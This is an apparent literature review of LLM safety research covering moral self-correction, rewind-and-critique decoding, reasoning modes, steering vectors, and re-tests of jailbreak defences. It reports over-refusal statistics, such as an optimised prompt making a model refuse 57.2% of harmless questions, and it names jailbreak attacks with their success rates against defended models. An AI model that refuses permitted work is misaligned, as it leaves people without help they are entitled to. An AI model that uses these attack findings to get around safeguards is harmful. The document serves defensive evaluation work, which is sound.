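*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Anthropic's models would avoid bias if asked to. The models had between 810 million and 175 billion parameters and 50 to 1,000 steps of training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each question came in three forms, none of which involved revising an earlier answer: on its own, with an instruction to avoid bias, and with that instruction plus a request to think first about how to follow it.

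One experiment used BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the model has to identify who was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A bias score measures how far a model's answers follow the stereotype when it picks a person instead. In a model with 175 billion parameters, the instruction alone lowered the score by about 43%, and the instruction with reasoning lowered it by about 84%.

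In another experiment, Ganguli and colleagues asked models to fill in a pronoun in sentences about sixty occupations, such as nursing, and compared the probability of a female pronoun with the share of women in each job. Without an instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every model size. The instruction lowered it only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. Adding reasoning lowered it almost to 0 in the largest model. When they instead told the same model to match the employment statistics, the correlation rose close to 1.

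In the last experiment, a law professor asks whether to admit a student to a course, and only the student's race changes. When told to ignore race, the largest model was 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than otherwise identical white students after 50 steps of RLHF. The gap closed at around 600 steps, and by 1,000 steps the model was 10 points more likely to admit the Black students.

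Ganguli and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-correct appears at 22 billion parameters. The pronoun experiment is the better evidence, because the smaller models had bias scores near zero on BBQ even without an instruction, which left almost nothing to correct. The threshold hasn't held for newer models. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, report that Mistral-7B's accuracy on BBQ's questions about age rose from 58.6% to 87.0% with an instruction and to 99.3% with reasoning. They also cite a model with 3.8 billion parameters that could self-correct after safety training.

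Self-correction of this kind is partly a product of training. Increasing only the amount of RLHF lowered the largest model's bias on BBQ with each of the three prompts, and most with the plain instruction. It had no clear effect on the pronoun task, which Ganguli and colleagues suspect was too easy. The same instruction had a larger effect after more RLHF, probably because RLHF makes models better at following instructions.

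Training alone wasn't enough either. In the admissions experiment, when the prompt had no instruction, more RLHF narrowed the gap but never closed it. Every model in the study had some RLHF, so the results don't show what a base model could do. They also concern bias in very short answers, which is a different problem from refusing to help with a crime.

### Is the correction superficial?

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, argue that self-correction is superficial. When they asked Mistral-7B to correct itself, its text became less toxic but its internal activations barely changed. They measured the activations by training a small classifier on toxic and non-toxic comments, taking a direction from its weights, and checking how the activations lined up with it. On their scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, the later layers scored about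 1.03 without self-correction and 0.98 at best with it.

Their reading of the model's answers supports the same conclusion. In 87% of 300 sampled cases, the model kept its earlier text and added milder text after it. One draft reported an athlete's insult to an opposing team, and the next version repeated the insult and added that many people had found it offensive. Additions like this can lower the toxicity score of the whole passage without removing the offending phrase. The problem would be worse with a dangerous request, because instructions for breaking into an account still work when a warning follows them.

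The examples are more convincing than the activation measurements. In another test on bias questions, Liu and colleagues put the correct answer into the instruction. Accuracy reached 100%, but the activations still resembled those for biased statements. One likely reason is that the question mentions the stereotype whatever the model answers. Since this similarity can stay high even when every answer is right, a small change in it is weak evidence about whether a correction was genuine.

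*Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, which has the same lead author, tests whether models can tell which of their own answers is better. A model rewrote toxic text over several rounds, then had to pick the less toxic of two versions drawn at random from the same series. Mistral-7B picked the less toxic version less often than it reduced toxicity by rewriting. Self-correction also made it worse at identifying the stereotyped group for four of six kinds of bias. Results were similar for two other models of about the same size. Liu and colleagues conclude that models correct themselves through shallow associations between words and lack any real sensitivity to harm.

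The comparison behind that conclusion puts the models at some disadvantage, because two versions drawn at random may be almost equally toxic, especially late in a series, when the text has nearly stopped changing. The success rate instead compares the first version with the last. A model could therefore fail on pairs with similar toxicity and still recognise a large difference.

The same paper tested comments from another model, which lowered Mistral-7B's average toxicity from 0.053 to 0.022. A plain instruction lowered it only to 0.043. When Mistral also wrote out its own reasoning, it relied on that reasoning more than on the comments, and toxicity fell only to 0.029.

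If self-correction is so shallow, it isn't obvious why it helps or why repeating it doesn't make the text drift. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation. They treat the model as answering under one of two "concepts", moral (m) or immoral (i), which the input makes more or less probable:

$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid m,x)\,p(m\mid x)+p(y\mid i,x)\,p(i\mid x)$$

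Suppose the model refuses the email request 95% of the time under the moral concept and 20% under the immoral one. It then refuses 57.5% of the time if the two concepts are equally probable, and 87.5% if an instruction raises the probability of the moral concept to 90%. On this account, repeating the instruction keeps the moral concept active and makes the model less uncertain, so its answers stop changing. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, rewriting toxic text took about six rounds to settle. On multiple-choice questions about bias and on recognising jailbreaks, all of the improvement came in the first round.

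To test the link with uncertainty, Liu and colleagues gave a simple classifier the change in activations between two rounds, and it correctly predicted whether uncertainty had risen 83% of the time. This shows only a correlation, and always guessing "fell" would also score well if uncertainty fell in most pairs. A model can also become confident in a harmful answer, so less uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean more safety. In another test, they inserted an immoral instruction partway through the series, and the activations immediately became more toxic despite the earlier moral instructions. This is worrying for any system in which users can add their own instructions.

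Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested cause and effect more directly in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Six models completed toxic sentence openings and then revised their completions. One revision lowered the average toxicity of Qwen2.5-7B's text from 0.573 to 0.191, and three more lowered it only to 0.154. Lee and colleagues measured how the average activations changed between the draft and the first revision, then added that change to the model's activations in a new conversation, without asking for a revision. On all six models, this reduced toxicity more than the revision prompt had. The comparison favours the injected change, because they report its best result over all the layers and strengths they tried, but the change clearly affects what the model writes.

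It also pointed in a similar direction to steering vectors, which Lee and colleagues computed from separate toxic and non-toxic texts. The resemblance was weaker when the prompt asked for more concise text instead. This suggests that a correction prompt works much like activation steering.

The model can do all this without understanding what was wrong with its draft. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to make harmless text toxic, average toxicity rose from 0.017 to 0.778 in one revision. The two sides of the dispute are more compatible than they sound, because a prompt can cause a real internal shift, small by some measures, that improves an answer's wording even if the model doesn't reliably recognise harm. If so, a model should be better at removing insults from its answers than at noticing that a polite, well-written answer is dangerous.

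### Deleting a bad start

A model that revises a finished draft has the harmful text in front of it, and often keeps it. Rewinding removes the text instead. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, built a method in which a model searches through possible continuations and judges them itself. It samples several short fragments, explores one, and answers a question about whether the result is harmful. "Harmless" counts as +1 and "harmful" as −1. The model answers the question twice with the options swapped, in case it simply prefers the option labelled A. Then it goes back to the start and chooses the next fragment X to explore by finding the highest value of

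$$v(X)+c\,p(X)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{X'}n(X')}}{1+n(X)}$$

Here v is the fragment's average score so far, p is its original probability, and n is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum runs over all the candidates, and c sets how strongly the search favours fragments it has rarely tried.

In the email example, the search first tries "Sure", the more probable opening, which scores −1. With c = 1, its value in the formula is now −1 + 0.6 × ½ = −0.7, while the value of the untried "Sorry" is 0.4. The search therefore tries "Sorry" next, which scores +1 and keeps the higher value from then on. After ten searches, "Sorry" has been tried nine times. If the final choice is made in proportion to these counts, the probability of a refusal has risen from 40% to 90%.

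RAIN raised LLaMA 30B's share of harmless answers from 82% to 97% on a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4. Helpfulness stayed about the same, so the gain didn't come just from failing to answer. LLaMA 30B is a base model, so this is the best evidence here that self-correction can work without earlier safety training. RAIN does use one small trained network, which measures how similar two fragments are so that a score for one can also count towards others like it.

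The method requires a great deal of extra generation. In the example, ten searches need twenty judgements before the first few words are final, and the process then repeats for the next fragment. Li and colleagues found this more efficient than sampling whole answers and discarding the bad ones. They also report that the added time is proportionally smaller for larger models.

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the overhead by rewinding only when a separate guard model detects harm. The system keeps the latest 40 tokens of the answer hidden from the user, and the guard checks the text every 20 tokens. If the guard finds harm, the system deletes the hidden tokens and asks the main model for a short self-criticism that begins with an apology. The self-criticism becomes part of the answer, and generation continues from there. The system can rewind up to five times.

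Without any intervention, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 12.28% of requests from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. The table compares different ways of continuing after a rewind. Quality is the percentage of comparisons won against GPT-4o's answers, and the wait is the average number of tokens for which a user sees nothing new.

| After deleting the harmful text | Harmful answers | Quality | Wait (tokens) |
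|---|---|---|---|
| Sample again | 10.06% | 58.3 | 66 |
| Begin with the apology | 6.09% | 55.2 | 54 |
| Ask for self-criticism | 5.79% | 54.7 | 58 |
| Ask for self-criticism that begins with the apology | 4.53% | 56.0 | 57 |

Deleting the unsafe text and sampling again helped little, because the model usually repeated the mistake. Asking the model to criticize its own answer worked much better, but so did inserting the opening words of an apology without asking it to reflect. Inserting "wait" instead of the apology worked about as well. Much of the benefit may therefore come from an opening that makes a refusal the natural way to continue, which fits the view that self-correction is a kind of steering.

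Adding more retries stopped helping once the rate of harmful answers reached about 4.5%. Holding back more tokens, which lets the system delete more of a bad answer, lowered the rate to about 1%, but it also lengthened the wait and gradually reduced quality. CARE is only partly self-correction, because the trained guard detects the problem and the main model only responds to it.

### Does more reasoning make answers safer?

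Latif and colleagues found that turning on Qwen3's thinking mode increased unsafe answers in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and at the three other sizes they tested, even though more reasoning could help a model notice what is wrong with a request. The comparison is fairly clean because the weights stay the same. At 8 billion parameters, the increase was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.0535). When the researchers counted harmful help in either the reasoning or the answer, the rate rose by 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points, and the difference was clear at every size.

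The model still reasons to some degree with thinking off, so the test compares more reasoning with less. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B in that mode produced traces of reasoning, such as writing "wait" in the middle of a mathematics answer.

Thinking doesn't make Qwen3 models safer in general, and results from other tests conflict on how its effect varies with size. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) gave Qwen3 models 2,000 harmful jailbreak-style requests, and thinking raised the share of harmful answers at every size, most of all in the largest model. In *SafeRBench* (2025), thinking increased risk in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, reduced it in mid-sized models, and increased it in the 235-billion-parameter model.

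What the model thinks about seems to matter more. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, gave models written rules for five settings, including children's stories, health education and software development. About half of the rules concern safety, and the rest concern the content and form of a helpful answer. Of the 1,500 requests, 1,000 invite the model to break a safety rule, many in disguised form. An answer counts as safe only if it breaks none. With the rules in every prompt, the effect of thinking depended on the size of the model:

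| Qwen3 size | Unsafe rate in Latif and colleagues' test, thinking off → on | Answers that broke a safety rule in Zhang and colleagues' test, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% → 52.8% | 43.5% → 47.2% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% → 40.8% | 44.7% → 47.4% |
| 4B | 16.4% → 18.9% | 40.9% → 36.5% |
| 8B | 18.3% → 20.0% | 37.5% → 33.3% |

One plausible explanation is that the larger models used their reasoning to apply the rules, while the smallest ones couldn't. The two tests also used different requests and judges, so the rules may not account for the whole difference. To find out, a researcher would have to run the same requests with and without the rules.

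Zhang and colleagues' own method, ALIGN3, controls what the model reasons about. The model first considers how to satisfy the rules on helpfulness. When it is about to stop thinking, the software inserts the safety rules and has it revise its plan. Before answering, it checks the plan against all of the rules. The combined score for an answer is

$$s=(1-\text{risk})\,(0.3+0.7\,b)$$

where risk is 1 if the answer breaks any safety rule and 0 otherwise, and b is the share of relevant helpfulness rules it follows. A safe answer that follows three quarters of them scores 0.825, a safe refusal that follows none scores 0.3, and an unsafe answer scores 0. These are the averages for Qwen3-14B:

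| Method | Safe answers | Helpfulness rules followed | Combined score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 64.3% | 70.6% | 51.0% | 946 |
| Thinking | 70.0% | 73.8% | 57.3% | 1,550 |
| Longer thinking | 70.1% | 73.5% | 57.3% | 1,837 |
| ALIGN3 | 76.4% | 74.8% | 62.9% | 1,832 |
| Answer, then revise 15 times | 67.2% | 77.6% | 58.0% | 37,626 |

Longer thinking and ALIGN3 used almost the same number of tokens. Longer thinking alone did not improve safety, but ALIGN3, which directs the reasoning at the rules, improved it by more than six percentage points. Because the model, requests and judge were the same, this is good evidence that the content of the reasoning caused the improvement.

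Answer-then-revise did worse than ordinary thinking on safety and used about 40 times as many tokens as a plain answer. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it lowered the share of safe answers from 56.9% to 52.8% and the combined score from 44.5% to 35.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model revised its answers poorly and had no outside signal that the revisions were poor.

They also tested RealSafe-R1-8B, the safety-trained model from the Harvard experiment, which allows a rough comparison with ALIGN3. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which descends from the same Llama model as RealSafe, ALIGN3 raised the share of safe answers from 53.7% to 58.7%. RealSafe gave safe answers 83.6% of the time, but it refused so often that it followed only 37.4% of the helpfulness rules, compared with 57.0% for the model using ALIGN3. RealSafe's combined score was still slightly higher, at 45.9% against 42.8%.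 GPT-5-chat, which OpenAI trained to give safe answers that are still useful, scored 93.7% on safety and 82.5% on helpfulness. It is a very different model, but its results suggest that safety training doesn't have to make a model refuse as often as RealSafe does.

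## Which reported gains have held up when others tested them again?

Most of the results so far come from people testing their own methods. They chose the models, the attacks and the judge, and they had more reason to tune their own method than its rivals. A retest by another team is a useful check, but the conclusions it supports depend on how much of the original test it keeps.

An exact replication uses the same model, requests, attacks, settings and judge. If its result differs from the original by more than chance would explain, one of the tests contains an error or the two differed in some unreported way. A re-test on another model shows how widely the gain applies, and a re-test with another judge shows whether the gain depends on how the researchers graded the answers. Suppose a defence lowers attack success from 80% to 5% on one model, but only from 20% to 15% on a newer one. The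 first result can still be correct, but an operator using the newer model should expect the smaller gain.

Most of the evidence on safety methods comes from re-tests that change the model, the judge or both, so a worse score does not by itself mean the original result failed to replicate. Shen and colleagues came closer than most to an exact replication when they tested SSD, a decoding method in which a small safety-trained model guides a large one. Prefilling attacks on Vicuna-7B succeeded against SSD about twice as often in their test as in the original.

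### Sixteen defences in one agent

In September 2026, Mia and colleagues published a comparison of sixteen defences that act when a model answers. They built one software agent with tools, retrieval and memory, and changed only the defence and the model that wrote the final answer, which was either Qwen3.5-4B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

In the main attack test, the researchers tried nine known jailbreak methods on the Llama model, using the first 50 harmful requests in AdvBench. GPT-5-mini counted an attack as successful if the answer gave usable help, such as instructions or code, and the researchers also checked by hand. With 50 requests per attack, one extra success raises an attack's success rate by 2 percentage points. The table shows five of the nine attacks, the average over all nine, and over-refusal on XSTest's 250 harmless questions, which the researchers measured separately.

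| Defence | AutoDAN | PAIR | GCG | DeepInception | CodeChameleon | Average of nine | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22% | 0% | 42% | 62% | 34.0% | 8.0% |
| In-context refusals | 66% | 20% | 0% | 16% | 46% | 20.2% | 7.2% |
| SafeDecoding | 28% | 16% | 0% | 44% | 40% | 17.6% | 6.4% |
| Optimised prompt (RPO) | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 57.2% |
| Self-Reminder | 20% | 6% | 0% | 8% | 18% | 6.4% | 22.0% |
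| SafeProbing | 12% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 5.1% | 6.4% |

All five defences lowered the average, so each reported gain held up at least partly. SafeProbing, which checks an answer for harm as the model writes it, did best of the five without raising over-refusal. Its developers had reported averages of 1.8% and 4.9% on two older models with their own set of attacks. SafeProbing's gain is the clearest case here of one that another team also found on a new model. On Qwen3.5-4B, though, SafeProbing raised over-refusal from 2.4% to 7.6%.

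The optimised prompt also had much the same effect as in the HiRoute experiments, where it prevented much of the harm but caused many needless refusals. On Llama 3.1, it lowered the success rates of the DeepInception and CodeChameleon attacks to 0% but raised over-refusal to 57.2%. It barely helped against AutoDAN.

The results for the two written prompts differ more from earlier ones. Xu and colleagues had compared both prompts with SafeDecoding. On Vicuna-7B, Self-Reminder still let DeepInception succeed every time and AutoDAN 70% of the time, far behind SafeDecoding. On Llama 3.1, Self-Reminder beat SafeDecoding on every attack except those that both stopped completely. This is probably because Llama 3.1 follows instructions better than Vicuna, which would make any reminder more effective. But Self-Reminder also made Llama 3.1 refuse more than three times as many harmless questions as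 SafeDecoding did, so the two defenses were not equally strict.

In-context refusals changed in the opposite direction. Xu and colleagues found that putting one example refusal in the prompt stopped the attacks on Llama 2 but made the model's ordinary answers much worse. On Llama 3.1, the same kind of prompt gave much weaker protection and left over-refusal almost unchanged. The example seems to have affected the newer model less in both respects.

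Small differences in these averages mean little. In-context refusals let through 91 of 450 attempts and SafeDecoding let through 79, and the attempts are not independent because all nine attacks used the same 50 requests. Some defences may also not have worked as designed. Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned refused every harmless question in this test, which their developers presumably did not intend, and other defences could have had less obvious setup problems.

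### SafeDecoding on three models

SafeDecoding uses a safety-tuned copy of the model to choose the first two tokens of an answer. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it almost completely stopped four attacks on Vicuna-7B. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) later compared it with their own decoding method in *SafeInfer*. They tested Llama-2-7b-chat, which the original paper also covered, as well as a newer model. Each cell gives attack success without SafeDecoding, then with it.

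| Attack | Original test, Llama 2 | Re-test, Llama 2 | Re-test, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 32% → 0% | 37% → 13% | 0% → 0% |
| AutoDAN | 2% → 0% | 44% → 9% | 76% → 28% |
| PAIR | 18% → 4% | 52% → 10% | 22% → 16% |
| DeepInception | 10% → 0% | 29% → 8% | 42% → 44% |

In the re-test on Llama 2, SafeDecoding prevented 65% to 81% of the attacks that succeeded without it. This is a substantial gain, but it doesn't match the near-zero attack success rates first reported. Part of the difference is probably due to how the answers were judged. Banerjee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each answer raised ethical concerns, which an answer can do without giving harmful help. By that measure, the undefended model failed on 20% of plain AdvBench requests, compared with 0% in the original test.

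SafeDecoding helped less on Llama 3.1. It blocked nearly two thirds of the AutoDAN attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, about a quarter of those using PAIR and none of those using DeepInception. DeepInception's success rate rose from 42% to 44%, but that is one extra success in 50 attempts, so it isn't evidence that SafeDecoding made the model more vulnerable.

The original keyword judge may have favoured SafeDecoding because the method makes stock refusal phrases more probable at the start of an answer, even if the model then goes on to help. The original paper's results for another model, Guanaco-7B, suggest that this can matter. SafeDecoding cut DeepInception's success rate on that model from 100% to 2% by the keyword count, but GPT-4's average harm rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell only from 4.34 to 2.54. If every answer had scored either 1 or 5, about 39% would still have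 been fully harmful. On Vicuna, the rating fell to 1.08, so SafeDecoding's success on that model does not depend on the keyword judge.

Banerjee and colleagues also used Mistral-7B but could not give SafeDecoding results for it. They write that they could not reproduce the method there because they did not know what fine-tuning data the expert model needed. The original paper had not tested Mistral, so there was no earlier figure to check. Xu and colleagues had published their code and a recipe for the data, but they warn that training the expert on public safety datasets can shift its first tokens so far from the original model's that the tokens the two share make no sense. The Mistral case points to a practical problem with decoders that need a trained expert, since someone with a different model has to train a new expert before finding out whether the method works.

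The evidence on SafeDecoding's side effects conflicts even more. In the Llama 2 re-test, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 17.8% to 80.3%. The paper's description of this measure is confusing because it mentions counting fully compliant answers, but its discussion clearly treats the figure as over-refusal. The original paper found only a small loss on MT-Bench, but that benchmark uses ordinary questions, so it would not reveal refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. On Llama 3.1, Mia and colleagues found that over-refusal fell slightly, to 6.4%. On Qwen3.5-4B it rose from 2.4% to 15.6%, and harmful answers to plain requests did not decrease.

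SafeDecoding may have failed on Qwen because it made the model skip its reasoning. The model used about 1,020 reasoning tokens per request without a defence and about 11 with SafeDecoding. A reasoning model's first tokens normally belong to its reasoning, so a decoder that forces those tokens could have this effect. Mia and colleagues did not test this. If this explanation is right, SafeDecoding, which was designed for the models of early 2024, fails here because newer models begin their answers differently.

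### What steering methods do on other models

Researchers have checked activation steering and related methods on many more models than they have most safety decoders. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) re-tested DoLa, function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of these three methods is a safety defence, but safety methods use similar techniques.

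DoLa is meant to make answers more factual. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and software can compute token probabilities from an early layer as well as the last. DoLa favours tokens whose probability grows most between the two. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and "Sydney" rises from 40% in the early layer to 45% in the last, while "Canberra" rises from 10% to 40%. Ordinary decoding would usually choose "Sydney", but DoLa chooses "Canberra" because its probability grew by a factor of 4, compared with 1.1 for "Sydney".

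The original DoLa paper reported results only for the Llama 1 family. In the 7-billion-parameter model, DoLa raised a measure of the probability given to true answers from 0.41 to 0.64. Da Silva and colleagues found that the calculation had left out a step that turns DoLa's scores into probabilities. This omission could raise or lower an answer's score because of its length. With the step included, DoLa raised the measure only to 0.52, about half the gain first reported.

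After a search for good settings, only Pythia 6.9B among nine other models gained much on that score. Six changed by no more than 0.01, and the two Qwen 2 models did worse, with the larger one falling from 0.63 to 0.46. In the models whose layers the researchers examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing with an earlier layer gave the decoder little useful information.

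Function vectors and task vectors are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. To make a function vector for a task such as finding opposites, researchers give a model prompts with ten examples each. They average the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens, then add up the averages. Adding this vector to the activations for a new word should make the model give its opposite without any examples. To make a task vector, researchers copy the model's whole activation at one layer from a prompt with examples. They then use it to replace the activation at that layer for a new prompt.

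Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and task vectors on eleven tasks, including opposites, past tenses, capital cities and translations. Function vectors reached at least 90% of the model's accuracy with five examples in its prompt in 20% of model and task combinations with the default settings, and in 52% after a search for better ones. Task vectors did so in 35%. The researchers looked for a cause in the models' architecture and training but did not find a clear one.

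The first stage of the method in *SafeInfer* uses a function vector for safety, made from harmful questions with safe answers. On Llama 2, this stage alone lowered the rate of harmful answers from 49.1% to 23.6% on one set of harmful requests, HEx-PHI, but raised it from 43.0% to 45.6% on another, TechHazardQA. On Mistral-7B, it raised the rate from 35.1% to 46.4% on HarmEval, the set from which Banerjee and colleagues had drawn the examples for the vector. Most of the full method's benefit came from its second stage, which subtracts the next-token scores of a model fine-tuned to be harmful.

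These results show that a direction or layer that works in one model may not work in another. A safety method such as InferAligner may still work on other models, but its near-zero jailbreak rates are weak evidence about other model families because they came from models built on LLaMA 2, with a donor from the same family.

### When a good average hides failures

Even on a single model, steering can work on average and still fail for many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality or attitudes. Each vector was the average difference between the activations for the answer that showed a behaviour and the answer that did not. They added the vector at several strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured the gap between the two answers'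 logits at each strength. They then fitted a line to these measurements and used its slope to score how well steering worked. A negative slope meant that steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

For several behaviours, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, meaning that steering moved the answers in the wrong direction. The average effect can still be positive in such cases. For example, if steering moves 60 questions by 3 units in the right direction and 40 questions by 1 unit in the wrong direction, the average effect is +1.4 units. A safety defence with that pattern would make a large minority of answers worse.

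Some of the variation came from how the answers were labelled. Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they made the vectors, but steering still worked much better for some sets of questions when the desired answer was labelled A, and for others when it was labelled B. The vectors had apparently picked up features of the question format. Much the same behaviours were easy or hard to steer in the two models they tested, Llama-2-7b-chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. This suggests that the behaviour itself matters a great deal, in addition to the differences between models that Da Silva and colleagues found.

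In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis made public in 2026, Braun (2025) studied why steering can be unreliable, using the same model, Llama-2-7b-chat, and 36 sets of questions from the same collection. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences in activations pointed in similar directions and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering direction. Braun also made vectors from seven styles of prompt. These vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. They generally succeeded or failed on the same behaviours, so rewording the prompts is unlikely to fix an unreliable vector.

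Braun's explanation is that a single straight direction is too simple to represent some behaviours. An operator could at least use the two measures as a warning before deployment. But neither study tested whether steering makes a model refuse harmful requests, so the share of inputs on which a refusal vector would make refusal less likely is unknown.

### The same standard for safety training

Safety training can be just as inconsistent. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu showed this in December 2025 by training reasoning models on three published safety datasets. Each dataset contains requests with long written reasoning and a safe answer. For the scores below, a reward model rated the models' answers to AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest).

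| Safety training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Supervised, SafeChain data | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Supervised, R2D-R1 data | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Supervised, STAR-1 data | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 requests | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, found that SafeChain made no difference to the DeepSeek model and made Qwen3 considerably less safe. STAR-1 improved safety by 0.39 on the DeepSeek model, but by only 0.05 on Qwen3 and 0.02 on Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, which has a different architecture. Granite started out safer than the DeepSeek model and so had less room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain its small gain, because the DeepSeek model ended up safer than Granite.

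The researchers suspect that the source of the data matters. STAR-1's answers came from DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs were also used to train the smaller DeepSeek model. That model assigned higher probability to STAR-1's text than Granite did, which fits this explanation. However, the comparison between datasets is flawed because the researchers trained the models for five passes through STAR-1 but only one through each of the others, where longer training damaged the models' reasoning.

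Reinforcement learning gave the highest safety score on both models in the table, and also improved safety on Granite. But Jia and colleagues were proposing this approach, so the result needs an independent re-test, just as a new decoder's would. They tested models of up to about 8 billion parameters and did not use jailbreaks designed to get past the training. Their second safety benchmark rewarded refusals, and none of their benchmarks measured refusals of harmless requests, so a higher safety score could partly reflect over-refusal.

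The STAR-1 safety dataset's results on a DeepSeek model did not predict its results on Granite well, and the same was true of the Self-Reminder prompt when it was tested on Vicuna and then Llama 3.1. An operator choosing between a prompt and a safety dataset therefore faces similar uncertainty about whether either will work as well on a different model.

### Why reported gains shrink

When the starting model is safer, a defence has fewer successful attacks to stop. A defence that stops nine in ten successful attacks lowers a success rate of 100% by 90 percentage points, but a rate of 10% by only 9. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that when eleven jailbreak methods were re-tested on twelve Llama and GPT models, success rates were generally lower in newer models, most clearly within the same model family. For example, GCG succeeded every time against undefended Vicuna in 2024, but never against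 Llama 3.1 in the test by Mia and colleagues, so that test can't show whether any defence still works against GCG.

Newer models aren't safer against every attack. AutoDAN succeeded 2% of the time against undefended Llama 2 in the original SafeDecoding paper, but 76% against Llama 3.1. The tests differ in other ways, including the judge, but Llama 3.1's greater ability may be part of the reason. *JailMeter* reports that smaller models sometimes resist complicated jailbreaks only because they can't follow instructions that larger models can.

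Testing few models makes it easy to mistake a feature of one model for a general effect, as happened with DoLa. Small samples add chance variation. In a test of 50 attacks, a drop in the success rate from 4% to 0% is a difference of two answers, and the true attack success rate could still be almost 6% even when a defence stops all 50.

The choice of judge can change a result even when the answers stay the same. *PandaGuard* (2025) compared a judge that mainly looks for refusal phrases with three language-model judges. Measured attack success was much higher throughout with the phrase-based judge, and its agreement with the others was between 0.071 and 0.126, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The choice of judge can also reverse which of two models looks safer. In a case that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude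 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between such judges' verdicts on individual answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that two judges can also produce the same overall rate while differing on many answers. For example, if each judge marks 20 of 100 answers as harmful but no answer is marked by both, both rates are 20% and the verdicts differ on 40 answers.

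A judge's errors can also depend on the model or the attack. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) reports that the gap between common judges varied across four models, even though all four derived from Mistral 7B. A defence that changes a model's answering style could therefore change its score without changing how much harm it prevents. Similarly, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cautions that a new attack with a higher success rate may only be better at getting the judge to count failed attacks as successes.

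*SoK* (2025), a review of attacks and defences, notes that papers run nominally the same attack with different helper models, decoding settings and numbers of tries, so one name can refer to different tests. PAIR, for example, uses a second language model to rewrite its prompts, so a stronger helper can make the attack stronger. Papers also differ in how much of each answer they generate and judge, which affects the success rate. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* recommends that new papers report results from several widely used judges. Judging the same answers again takes little compute compared with running the attacks or training a defence.

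## What does each approach cost?

Most of the work in safety fine-tuning happens before a model is deployed, when developers collect data, train the model and check the result. A prompt or decoding method is usually easier to set up, but it can add tokens, delay or a helper model to every request. With either approach, the model may also refuse harmless requests, give worse answers or lose some of its ability at tasks such as mathematics.

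### Harmless requests with a defence in place

Mia and colleagues also measured side effects on XSTest when they compared sixteen defences. Over-refusal and utility were measured on its harmless questions, and utility is the judge's average rating of the answers. Time is the average number of seconds the agent took per request. Among the defences, SmoothLLM runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a request, and Self Eval uses self-evaluation.

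| Defence | Qwen3.5-4B: over-refusal | Utility | Time (s) | Llama-3.1-8B: over-refusal | Utility | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 76.4% | 72 | 8.0% | 76.0% | 14 |
| Self-Reminder | 4.8% | 81.6% | 67 | 22.0% | 75.3% | 15 |
| In-context refusals | 7.6% | 72.9% | 79 | 7.2% | 76.5% | 13 |
| Optimised prompt (RPO) | 16.0% | 64.3% | 194 | 57.2% | 52.7% | 150 |
| SafeDecoding | 15.6% | 57.1% | 32 | 6.4% | 75.2% | 15 |
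| SafeProbing | 7.6% | 72.0% | 141 | 6.4% | 74.6% | 16 |
| Self Eval | 4.4% | 73.1% | 73 | 5.2% | 77.5% | 14 |
| SmoothLLM | 10.0% | 60.1% | 825 | 10.0% | 66.6% | 59 |

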